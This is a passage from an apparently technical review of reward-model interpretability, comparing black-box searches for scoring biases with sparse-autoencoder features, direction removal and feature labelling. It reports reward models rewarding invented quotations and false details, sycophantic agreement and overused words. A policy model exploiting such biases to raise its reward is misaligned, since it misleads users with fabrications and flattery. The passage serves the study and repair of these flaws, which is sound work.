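| Precise_IF | 0 | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

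Apologies predict the preferred response in the safety subset, but that alone doesn't show a bias. If the right reply to a request for someone's personal information is a refusal, and refusals often begin with "sorry", then a good reward model would also prefer most of the responses that apologise. Another pattern in the Ties subset is the name of a Harry Potter house, which *UNMASK* attributes to noise from one topic.

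This experiment did not include a reward model, and other results in the paper show that models don't always rely on the patterns that predict labels in a dataset. *UNMASK* found ten patterns in a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It then tested whether two small language models relied on each pattern by editing it out. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither model seemed to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, though that test had only 27 edited pairs. On film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing them had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. A reward model trained on data like RewardBench 2 might similarly be unaffected by many of the patterns found there.

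Predicates make the edits easier to check. After a rewriter removes a pattern, the program runs the predicate again, which shows for certain whether the pattern is gone. This check doesn't cover the rest of the text, so off-target changes are still possible.

The description attached to a predicate can also be wrong. One pattern for film reviews is described as "favorite" or "favorites" in a negative context, but its code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the text, so it also returns true for a review that contains "know" or "another". The pattern predicts positive reviews, which would be strange for a negative context but makes sense for reviews that merely mention a favourite. The predicate passed the automatic check and the statistical tests, and its results are repeatable, but a reader who saw only the description would misunderstand them.

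Most of the biases that Wang and colleagues found would be hard to express as executable tests. Triple spacing is an exception, since the code only has to check for three spaces in a row. A test could also find quotation marks near the word "spokesperson", but it could not determine whether the quotation was invented.

This limit makes the empty result on the Precise_IF subset hard to interpret. *UNMASK* acknowledges that the subset may have no surface pattern, or one that predicates can't express. The name suggests that the subset tests whether responses follow precise instructions. If so, a short answer would be right for one prompt and wrong for another, so no fixed rule about length or formatting would predict the preferred response across the subset. A reward model could still have strong biases on those prompts that this search would not have found.

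## Features inside the reward model and their labels

Researchers can test rubrics, explanations and predicates without looking inside the reward model. With white-box access, they can instead start from the activations, find the parts that raise or lower the score, and then describe those parts in words.

### From an activation to a sum of features

After reading a prompt and a response, a typical reward model holds a long list of numbers for the last token, the final activation h. It also has a weight vector w, a list of the same length that stays the same for every response. The score is

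r = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a software library for studying reward models around this formula.

In an 8-billion-parameter model, h has 4,096 numbers. A single product in the sum rarely has a clear meaning on its own, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a feature is more active the further h extends in its direction.

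A sparse autoencoder learns such directions without being told what to look for. It has two parts. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and c is a fixed list of numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between h and the rebuilt version. In a common design called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Without a limit like this, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every response, too many for anyone to interpret.

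Substituting this sum into the formula for the score gives

r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + constant

Each feature adds its activation times w·dᵢ to the score, so w·dᵢ is the number of points the feature adds per unit of activation. For example, if activation vectors had only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.2) and a list feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6), then w·d would be 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6. Because w·dᵢ doesn't depend on the response, a researcher can calculate it for every feature without running the reward model.

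In the limescale example, response A scored 1.2 and response B scored 2.8. Suppose that three features are active:

| Feature | w·d | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | +0.6 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Praise for the question | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Concrete steps | +0.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | +0.7 |

In this invented example, the contributions account for 1.5 points of B's 1.6-point lead. The remaining 0.1 comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

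The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h, not to preserve the score, so the part of h it misses can matter to the score even when that part is small. A direction that makes up very little of h but aligns closely with w could change the score a lot and still not get its own feature.

The formula also works only for the final activation. Features from an earlier layer pass through the remaining layers, which can amplify, cancel or combine them, so w·d no longer gives their effect. Most published work on reward models uses earlier layers. Nadaf states the formula for sparse autoencoders but has not yet tried it on one. The next experiments Nadaf lists include testing whether a small number of features accounts for most of the reward.

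### Removing features one at a time

In 2024, two researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The autoencoders had about 32,000 features per layer. The researchers measured a feature's effect by deleting it from the activations, running the remaining layers and recording the change in score. Testing every feature this way would have taken too long, so they used a faster approximation to pick 300 and then tested those by deletion. They used the 2,000 response pairs with the largest gaps in score.

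One feature was active on "I don't know", and deleting that feature raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features that lowered the score were active on repeated text and web addresses. Features for thanking someone and admitting a mistake raised the score. The researchers then wrote new responses to test these interpretations. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised its score, and telling users they were right raised the score a lot.

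The features led the researchers to real preferences, but deleting them removed only part of these effects. Deleting three features lowered the score for the apologies without fully removing the effect, and part of the effect of web addresses remained even after five deletions. The researchers also failed to confirm their interpretations of features active on film titles and famous names. The reward model was weak, built on GPT‑J, an early open language model, so preferences this crude may not appear in current reward models.

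### Features that separate safe from unsafe responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety-related features. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the network, allowing 64 features to be active at a time. They trained it first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, because that token, usually a punctuation mark, tends to carry information about the whole sentence.

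To find the relevant features, they gave each one a contrast score:

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

Here a⁺ is the feature's total activation over the preferred responses, a⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features. C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. GPT‑4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating.

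To test these 32 features, they ranked the training pairs by how strongly the features favoured the preferred response, reversed the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new reward model on the altered data. If the features track safety, the new model should get worse at judging safety and stay about as good at ordinary chat. The results below are for the smaller model, in percent correct on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2.

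| How the researchers picked the pairs to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT‑4o mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features were much better than the other methods at damaging only safety. They were less useful for cleaning the data. Deleting the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety figure from 92.3% to 94.2%, but deleting pairs at random gave figures from 91.2% to 93.0%, so part of that gain could be chance.

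This is good evidence that the 32 features track safety in the data. It is weaker evidence about what the reward model rewards, because the contrast score doesn't involve the reward, and a feature could be more active in preferred responses without affecting their reward. Shi and colleagues tested this for one feature, which is related to refusing harmful requests. When they multiplied its activation by five, the reward for preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. That feature affects the reward, but they did not report the same test for the other 31.

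### Building the score out of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model whose score depends on nothing but features. They call it SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, threw away all the later layers, and gave each feature a weight of its own:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

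where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. This formula is exact. There are no later layers to complicate it, and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture can't affect the score. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which 192 at most are active for any response, so a researcher could list every contribution to a score on a few pages.

Restricting the score in this way did not obviously make it less accurate. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an older Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing its trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4%. The two smaller SARMs scored 62.5% and 64.2%. But newer conventional models do better. Skywork-V2-8B, which is not in that comparison, scored 89.4% when Fein and colleagues ran the benchmark.

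SARM also makes it easy to change a preference. The researchers picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and scores for all other responses barely changed. Under SARM's formula, changing a weight affects only the responses in which its feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows that this feature is rarely active outside good responses to safety prompts. The researchers report how the scores shifted but not whether the model ranked responses better afterwards.

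Each feature may no longer stand for a single idea. After training the autoencoder on general text, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the layers below it on preference data. Those layers could have learned to activate a feature on quite different text from before. The researchers labelled the features only after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model.

### A large contribution may have a small effect

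Nadaf tested whether a part's contribution to an ordinary reward model's score measures how much that part matters, using whole components as the parts instead of features. Each layer adds two outputs to the running total that becomes h. One comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Multiplying each output by w gives 64 contributions in a 32-layer model. These contributions, the input's contribution, and the constant b add up exactly to the score.

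Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching, which means replacing a component's activations on the preferred response with those from the dispreferred response and measuring how much the score changes. The rank correlation between contributions and effects averaged −0.256 for an older Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, another open reward model. It would be close to 1 if the components with large contributions also had large effects. For one pair of responses, the last layer's MLP contributed 5.60 points but had almost no effect when patched, while patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

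Nadaf's explanation is that the network is redundant, so other parts compensate when a late component changes. Redundancy can't explain the last MLP's result, because only a rescaling step follows it. That MLP may contribute about as much to the dispreferred response as to the preferred one, in which case swapping its two outputs would change little. The large effect of the first layer isn't surprising, since replacing its output is almost the same as replacing the words themselves.

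The two averages deserve little weight. They come from a single-author preprint about two models from 2024. The correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125 and are based on only three pairs per model, while some of the paper's other measurements use about 695. The paper also reports three negative correlations, but its table shows four. The general warning doesn't depend on these numbers, because a component can affect the score through every later layer, and its direct contribution leaves out those effects. Nadaf's paper leaves open how far contributions and effects differ for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

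### Starting from a bias that already has a name

Fein and colleagues avoided the need to interpret features by choosing the bias first and then finding a direction for it. To find a direction for hedging, they wrote pairs of answers such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" and "The answer is 12". They averaged the final activations for each kind of answer, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then removed it from every activation:

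h_new = h − (p·h)p

By the formula for the score, this changes the reward to

r_new = r − (p·h)(w·p)

If p·h is 2 for a hedged answer and w·p is −0.5, hedging lowers the answer's score by one point, and removing the direction restores that point. Answers for which p·h is 0 keep their scores.

The table shows percentages before and after removal for two of the five reward models, Skywork-V2-8B and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The figures come from maths questions, except for the hedging row, which averages four datasets.

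| Measure | Skywork-V2-8B | Allen Institute model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct answer is long | 67.7 → 69.8 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 27.1 → 0.8 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Variation in accuracy between positions A to D | 7.6 → 7.7 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion when it knew the answer | 51.0 → 46.9 | 75.6 → 88.7 |
| Agrees with a right suggestion when it didn't | 50.2 → 29.0 | 96.3 → 27.6 |

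The penalty for hedging almost disappeared. The length bias shrank a great deal in several models, but the change in Skywork-V2-8B was not significant. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in a list of options, decreased only in some models. Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

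Removing a direction worked poorly for sycophancy. It usually made the models less willing to accept correct suggestions. On maths questions, it also made the Allen Institute model more likely to accept wrong ones, though it made that model less likely to do so on the other three datasets. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is too entangled with useful signals for a single direction to fix. But they built their direction by comparing answers that agree with the user's suggestion to answers that don't, whether or not the suggestion was right, so removing it would be expected to remove helpful agreement too. Directions built only from cases where the user was wrong might work better, so this result does not prove that the method cannot fix sycophancy.

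They also put reward models' sensitivity to the style of particular language models in the resistant group. In all five reward models, the correlation between a response's score and how typical it was of a given language model averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4.

How accurately these directions are named depends on the pairs used to find them. The hedged answer in the example is also seven words longer than the direct one, so its direction may partly represent length. Fein and colleagues checked this direction on other data. They found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing it changed which response the reward model preferred, and asked GPT‑5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each response expressed. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the others. The direction is therefore related to uncertainty,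 though it may also represent other things.

### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder's features have numbers but no names, so researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and asking a language model what the texts have in common. For SARM, GPT‑4o received the texts with their activations and returned a short explanation and a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that all the texts fitted a clear pattern.

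A vague label can easily earn a score like this because GPT‑4o sees only texts that activate the feature, so it can't notice that the label also fits thousands of texts that don't. For one SARM feature labelled "General advice", GPT‑4o's explanation describes "a consistent pattern of diverse contexts". One of the feature's example texts, a sentence about making code reusable, also appears among the examples for a feature labelled "Calculations and programming". The examples for a feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about sausages and advice on using aliases to keep a low profile. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some features have unclear meanings.

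Researchers can also reuse existing labels. *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a preference model on sparse autoencoder features, took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. It reports that four of the ten features most relevant to truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. Of the labels it lists, "WRONG, untrue remarks" fits that description well, but "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" is a looser match.

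Shi and colleagues checked GPT‑4o's ratings of safety relevance against people's ratings on 500 random features. The ratings matched more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. But both read the same example texts, so they could easily misread a feature in the same way. They could also agree on a feature's topic but miss how the texts that activate it treat that topic. The top-ranked safety feature has a contrast score of +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred responses, which are mostly the safer ones. Yet its label describes content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it is active on refusals that mention such material. A developer who trusted the label would probably conclude that the reward model rewards harmful content.

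A stricter test of a label is to use it to predict activations on texts that the labeller never saw. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of this kind in 2023 for individual neurons in a language model. GPT‑4 wrote a label for each neuron, then used only the label to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. They scored each label by how well the guesses correlated with the real activations. Later that year, Huang and colleagues examined those labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels. Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to label than neurons, but neither SARM nor SAFER reports a test of this kind.

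Even a label that predicts activations perfectly can mislead people about what the reward model rewards. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and measured how closely each aligned with w in the older Skywork model, where 1 is a perfect match. Confidence scored 0.26 and hedging scored 0.25, so the model appears to reward both, although they are nearly opposites. The six directions may share something else that the model rewards, such as fluent writing. When Nadaf compared more and less confident versions of the same answer, the model scored the less confident ones higher, but that test used only two pairs.

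## How searching for sentences differs from searching for features

Nadaf's two seemingly conflicting results for confidence could both be right, because one is about a direction inside the network and the other is about a change to the text.

In their search for sentences, Wang and colleagues start with a sentence, such as "Triple spaces between words", and test it by editing responses and reading the scores, which can prove the sentence wrong. Zhang and colleagues searched for features when they built SARM, and only afterwards asked GPT‑4o to put the numbered features into words. Their measurements apply to the numbered feature, so they hold even if its label is wrong.

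| | Searching for sentences | Searching for features |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts, responses and scores | Usually the activations too |
| What the search covers | Sentences that a language model proposes | Directions that an autoencoder has learned |
| What a positive result claims | Adding the attribute raises the score on average | The feature is one route by which the score rises |
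| How it often goes wrong | The edit changes something else, or nobody proposes the right sentence | The label is wrong, or the feature hardly affects the score |

### A total effect and a single route

Suppose a rewriter adds an apology to the start of an answer. A feature for apologies raises the score by 0.6 points. But the edit also delays the answer and makes it sound less certain, and the features for delay and uncertainty lower it by 0.2 and 0.7 points. For this pair of answers, the total effect of adding an apology is therefore −0.3, although the apology feature contributes +0.6.

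To predict what a language model will learn, a developer needs to know the total effect on the score, because training rewards whole responses. Changing the reward model requires knowing how much each feature contributes to that total. Someone who knew only that apologies lower the score might delete the apology feature, which would increase the penalty from 0.3 points to 0.9.

A positive R(A) doesn't show that the reward model has a feature for the attribute, and finding a feature that raises the score doesn't show that adding the matching attribute would raise the score.

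### The case for sentences

The argument for starting with sentences is that developers mostly want to know how a reward model treats responses, that ordinary language can describe those responses, and that anyone who can submit text and read scores can test the description. If all three claims are true, there is little reason to look inside the network. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers routinely run black-box audits like theirs.

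The premise about what developers want is more convincing for finding a bias than for fixing one, because fixing a bias often requires knowing its cause. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest biases such as triple spacing as targets for researchers who study networks' internals. Features can also be used to make the repair. The method in *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that differ in format, finds the features corresponding to that difference, and suppresses them while the reward model is scoring. The researcher still has to name the format to write the pairs. This method requires no retraining, whereas SARM and *SparseRM* use features to build new reward models.

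Testing on outputs alone has the weaknesses of rewriting, and it can only test sentences that have been proposed. Wang and colleagues checked how often their proposer would suggest an attribute they knew mattered. They chose three attributes that simple code can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to a reward model's scores for responses with the attribute, plus random noise to represent other influences on the score.

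For the "Sure" opening, the proposer could suggest the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer doesn't only list attributes that separate high scores from low ones, and may suggest "Sure" just because many responses start that way. The proposer's success depended heavily on how many of the sampled responses had the attribute, and was highest when many had it and many didn't. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the exact figures mean little. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. They could still have missed rare ones.

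### Preferences that may have no short summary

Assuming that words can describe a reward model's preferences raises a different kind of difficulty. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response, rather than sampling answers or guessing at attributes. That meant about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma-based models and 128,000 for the Llama 3-based ones.

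For one-token answers to that question, the result is a complete record of each model's preferences, but it is still hard to summarise. One small model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). It gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

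Christian and colleagues tested two simple summaries. Words with positive associations scored higher, as one would hope when the question asks for the greatest thing. Common words also tended to score higher. When the question asked for the "best" thing, this was true of all ten models, but of only two after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. When it asked for the "worst" thing, it was true of seven models before that correction and eight after. So whether common words score higher depends on the model and on one word of the prompt. "Sonder" doesn't fit the pattern, because it is rare yet scored highly as both the best thing ever and the worst.

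These results don't prove that no short summary exists, since the researchers tried only a few. A summary can also be useful without being complete. For example, saying that several of the models gave very low scores to words for minority groups briefly describes a serious fault. Christian and colleagues compared the models with people by using a website where 12,515 users had voted on pairs of things, people and concepts. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. That gap is very large, although the website's users aren't a representative sample of people.

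It is also unclear how much one-word answers reveal about ordinary responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) doubt in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that the findings extend to realistic prompts, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that single tokens limit what they can conclude. A quirk about one word may hardly matter in a 200-word response. Still, if the preferences behind one-word answers are this irregular, a handful of sentences will probably leave out much of what a reward model prefers in longer answers.

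Feature labels share this difficulty because they have to be short too. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that labels are often superficial because researchers infer them from how a model behaves. Their method inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the later layers to describe it. This worked for features that the language model had not seen in training, but the output is still a short description, with the same limits.

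One advantage of searching for features is that a developer can delete a feature that nobody knows how to name, while a search for sentences misses any preference that nobody can put into words.

### The case for features

Supporters of searching for features can argue that a dictionary of features can contain things nobody would think to propose, and that it can show what else a rewrite changed. A search for sentences can't easily do either.

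The claim about unexpected features is plausible because an autoencoder learns from activations, without a list of suspected biases. It can also learn a feature for a property that the sampled responses lack. Triple spacing never appeared in Wang and colleagues' unedited responses, but an autoencoder trained on varied internet text might have learned a feature for odd spacing. If that feature were in the final layer, a researcher could read its weight in the score directly.

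An autoencoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct activations, so a rare property may not get a feature. A feature that looks like a discovery can also turn out to track something simple. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, 2026) used the reward from reinforcement learning to select an autoencoder's training data, aiming to find features for good reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. A small subset of the 16,384 features separated good solutions from bad ones with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation.

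Nagilla then tested much simpler methods. A classifier using only word frequencies ranked a good solution above a bad one 75% to 83% of the time. Three cues about form, including length and whether the final answer was in a box, gave the correct ranking 70% of the time. Among the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. An autoencoder trained without the reward didn't separate the two groups at all, so Nagilla attributes the 0.79 to overfitting.

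Two of the features had readable labels, one about symbolic mathematics and one about procedural and evaluative language. Someone who saw only those labels could easily have concluded that the reward favoured careful reasoning. Reading a few dozen solutions would probably have suggested the duller explanation.

The claim about rewrites comes from one of the two researchers who studied the GPT‑J reward model in 2024. Someone who shortens a response to test a preference for length may also remove the full stop at the end, which may itself affect the reward. Comparing the active features before and after the edit would reveal this unintended change.

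This could help with the bare refusals to which Wang and colleagues' rewriters added advice. It was unclear whether the reward model favoured the advice or just penalised bare refusals. If most of the gain came through a feature for short refusals, the advice would not be the main cause. The comparison would work only if the dictionary had such a feature and its label were right. Even then, the answer would probably be partial, as it usually was when the 2024 researchers deleted features.

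Wang and colleagues report that their first experiments in looking for undesirable features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful", though they still think the approach is viable and deserves more study. They give this result in a single sentence and don't describe the experiments. The fault could lie with the autoencoder, the choice of layer, the labels or the way they selected features, so the result is only weak evidence against the approach. The 2024 evidence for the approach is not much stronger, because those researchers didn't check whether reading the highest-scoring responses would have led them to the same preferences.

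### Finding features in the data and then describing them

Some methods combine the two approaches. Movva and colleagues begin with features, but these describe pairs of responses rather than the inside of a reward model. For each pair in a preference dataset, they embed both responses and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature's activation is positive if the first response has more of the property it represents, and negative if the second does.

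GPT‑5 reads five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes what distinguishes the two responses. To test the description, another language model uses it on 300 other pairs to decide which response fits better. The researchers keep the description if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's activations. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

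P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, in words. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit just for being more common in long responses.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. Many of those refusals were right, and the users had chosen the unsafe alternative. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that most strongly activated this feature. This raised the score of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would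 score 25%, and barely changed its other scores. The researchers could find this problem without suspecting it in advance, which supports the claim that features can reveal what nobody thought to propose.

The features also predicted people's choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over chance was about two thirds that of an ordinary reward model on the same data.

The descriptions are less reliable than the features. On average across the datasets, about 20 of the 32 features got a description that passed the test, and the average correlation across features was 0.33. A correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, but such a description explains only about 3% of the variation in a feature's activations. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples as well.

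A description can be accurate without explaining the preference. In one of their results, from a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability just wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. A developer reading the description might instead conclude that the annotators don't care about the environment, although 75% of them described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist.

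These estimates are correlations, like the difference in average scores between responses with and without an attribute. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it causes them.

Their method needs no access to a reward model's activations, because the embeddings come from a separate model. To study a reward model instead of people, a researcher could replace the human choices with the reward model's own. Each description could then serve as an attribute in Wang and colleagues' edit test. For example, measuring R(A) for sustainability on questions about home insulation, where the subject is relevant, would show whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment had learned to penalise it there.

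### Starting with reasons and fitting directions to them

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, work in the opposite order. They give a language model pairs of options, such as two films or two chatbot responses, and ask it for reasons to choose each one. The model then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For chatbot responses, the dimensions include conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance.

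Next, the language model compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its verdicts into a score s for every option. The researchers then look for the direction v in a text encoder's embeddings that best predicts those scores. It minimises

sum over options of (s − v·φ)² + a‖v‖²

where φ is the option's embedding, ‖v‖² is the squared length of v, and the constant a sets a penalty that discourages extreme directions. The words exist before the direction, so nobody has to guess what the direction means. A direction can still be a poor match for its name if the embeddings don't capture the property well.

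Wojtowicz and colleagues report that 15 directions cover 6.2% of the variation in chatbot responses, compared with about 15% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. They also report that the chatbot directions recover 14.4% of the optimum, which implies that the best possible set of 15 would cover about 43% of the variation. The chatbot directions also overlap with one another more than those in the other domains do.

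To get the 6.2% figure, the researchers take two options at random, subtract their embeddings, and measure how much of the variance in those differences lies along the directions. The calculation doesn't use people's preferences, so 6.2% isn't the share of preferences that the dimensions explain. Two random chatbot responses may well answer different questions, in which case much of the difference between them is presumably about topic. A dimension like conciseness can't capture differences in topic, and a developer comparing two responses to the same prompt wouldn't want it to.

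Directions with low coverage can still predict choices well. In experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices about moral dilemmas or films. Models that used only the named directions predicted these choices at least as well as models that used the directions with the highest possible coverage, although the named directions covered only about half as much variation. The researchers did not run this experiment with chatbot responses, so it is unknown whether 6.2% coverage is enough to predict people's choices between those.

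The experiment with films also suggests that sentences people find convincing may not improve predictions. Some participants could confirm or remove the reasons that the model had inferred from their choices. Their corrections did not make its predictions more accurate (accuracy fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, well within chance), but they clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used the corrections.

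### Comparing the two on the same task

Movva and colleagues' paper has the closest thing to a direct comparison. They ran their method and Inverse Constitutional AI, which starts with sentences, on the same human preference data. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and important ones that Inverse Constitutional AI missed, including the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena.

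This favours features, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers were testing their own method against someone else's. Counting significant preferences also suits their method, which is meant to list them, while Findeis and colleagues designed theirs to reproduce the annotators' choices from a short list of principles. The comparison involved neither a reward model nor edited responses, so it doesn't show which approach would find more biases in Wang and colleagues' sense.

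Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches on the same reward model, though one would not be hard to design. Using the same prompts, one team would search for sentences while another searched for features and labeled them. The researchers would then treat each label as an attribute and test both sets of attributes on new prompts, with the same edits, judge and statistical tests. They could compare how many biases each search found, how strong those biases were, and how many only one search found.

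The two teams would also need to test the same number of candidates. A feature search can produce tens of thousands, far more than the 6,400 that Wang and colleagues' search could cover, so the team using it might win just by testing more.

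## How general, complete and useful a description must be

Comparing two searches by the number of biases they confirm ignores differences in the quality of the descriptions. A description can pass the edit test and still have the wrong scope or cover only a small part of what the reward model prefers. It may also add nothing to what a sensible judge would have guessed, or describe a preference that no language model will learn in training.

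### Finding the right scope

On prompts about invented events, quoting a named official without a citation raised the score by 1.21 points on average. In one pair from Wang and colleagues, a user asks whether the Continental Times corrected a poll. The original response declines to answer, and the rewriter adds that the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said "That's false."

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the reward model favours invented details more generally. Before seeing the test results for the quotation, they wrote a broader attribute by hand, which asks for specific false details about the event that are "not overtly wrong". It raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, though the judge preferred the edited version only 15.6% of the time. They had told the rewriters not to turn refusals into answers, so such changes probably don't explain the gain. They conclude that a description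 from the search may be a special case of a more general bias, or may only be correlated with the property that raises the reward.

The larger effect doesn't prove that the broader description is right. A rewriter asked to add invented details may add several, while one asked to add a quotation adds only one. Some of the invented details may also be quotations. A better test would add one sentence of the same length each time and include cases that fit only the broader description. The effects below are made up to illustrate such a test.

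| Sentence added to the response | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Invented quotation from a named official | +1.2 |
| Invented date or figure, with no quotation | +1.1 |
| True and specific detail | +0.1 |
| Vague remark | 0.0 |

With these results, "invented detail" would have the right scope. "Uncited quotation" would be too narrow, because invented dates work nearly as well, and "specific detail" would be too broad, because true details add almost nothing. In general, a description has the right scope if every kind of case it covers shows the effect and the nearest kinds outside it don't.

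If true details also added 1.1 points, the reward model would favour specific details whether or not they were true. That is quite plausible, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters often can't check a fact. The test would also need prompts about real events, because almost any specific detail about an invented event is false.

Sometimes no ordinary phrase has the right scope. After OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward signal, staff searched the training data of GPT‑5.5 for similar habits. They identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused words, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. "Goblins" is therefore too narrow and "creatures" too broad, and no common category includes pigeons and ogres but excludes frogs. A plain list of words may be the best description available. (The list comes from what language models wrote, so the reward signal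 itself may have had a somewhat different scope.)

*RewardExplainer* measures scope directly by having a judge grade each set of explanations from 0 to 2 on whether it claims a broader or narrower difference than the two responses support. For the FsfairX reward model, the trained explainer averaged 1.65, GPT‑4o 1.37 and the fixed list of attributes 1.06. But the judge sees only one pair of responses and no scores, so the grade measures how well an explanation fits the text. "Adds an uncited quotation" and "adds an invented detail" both fit the Jane Doe pair, and choosing between them would require scores for other responses.

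### How much a search misses

The natural measure of completeness is recall, the share of a reward model's biases that a search finds. Nobody knows how many biases a real reward model has, so Wang and colleagues tested their proposer by planting bonuses for responses that open with "Sure" or contain section headers or lists. They used one model as both the reward model and the judge, adding the bonus to its score in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second.

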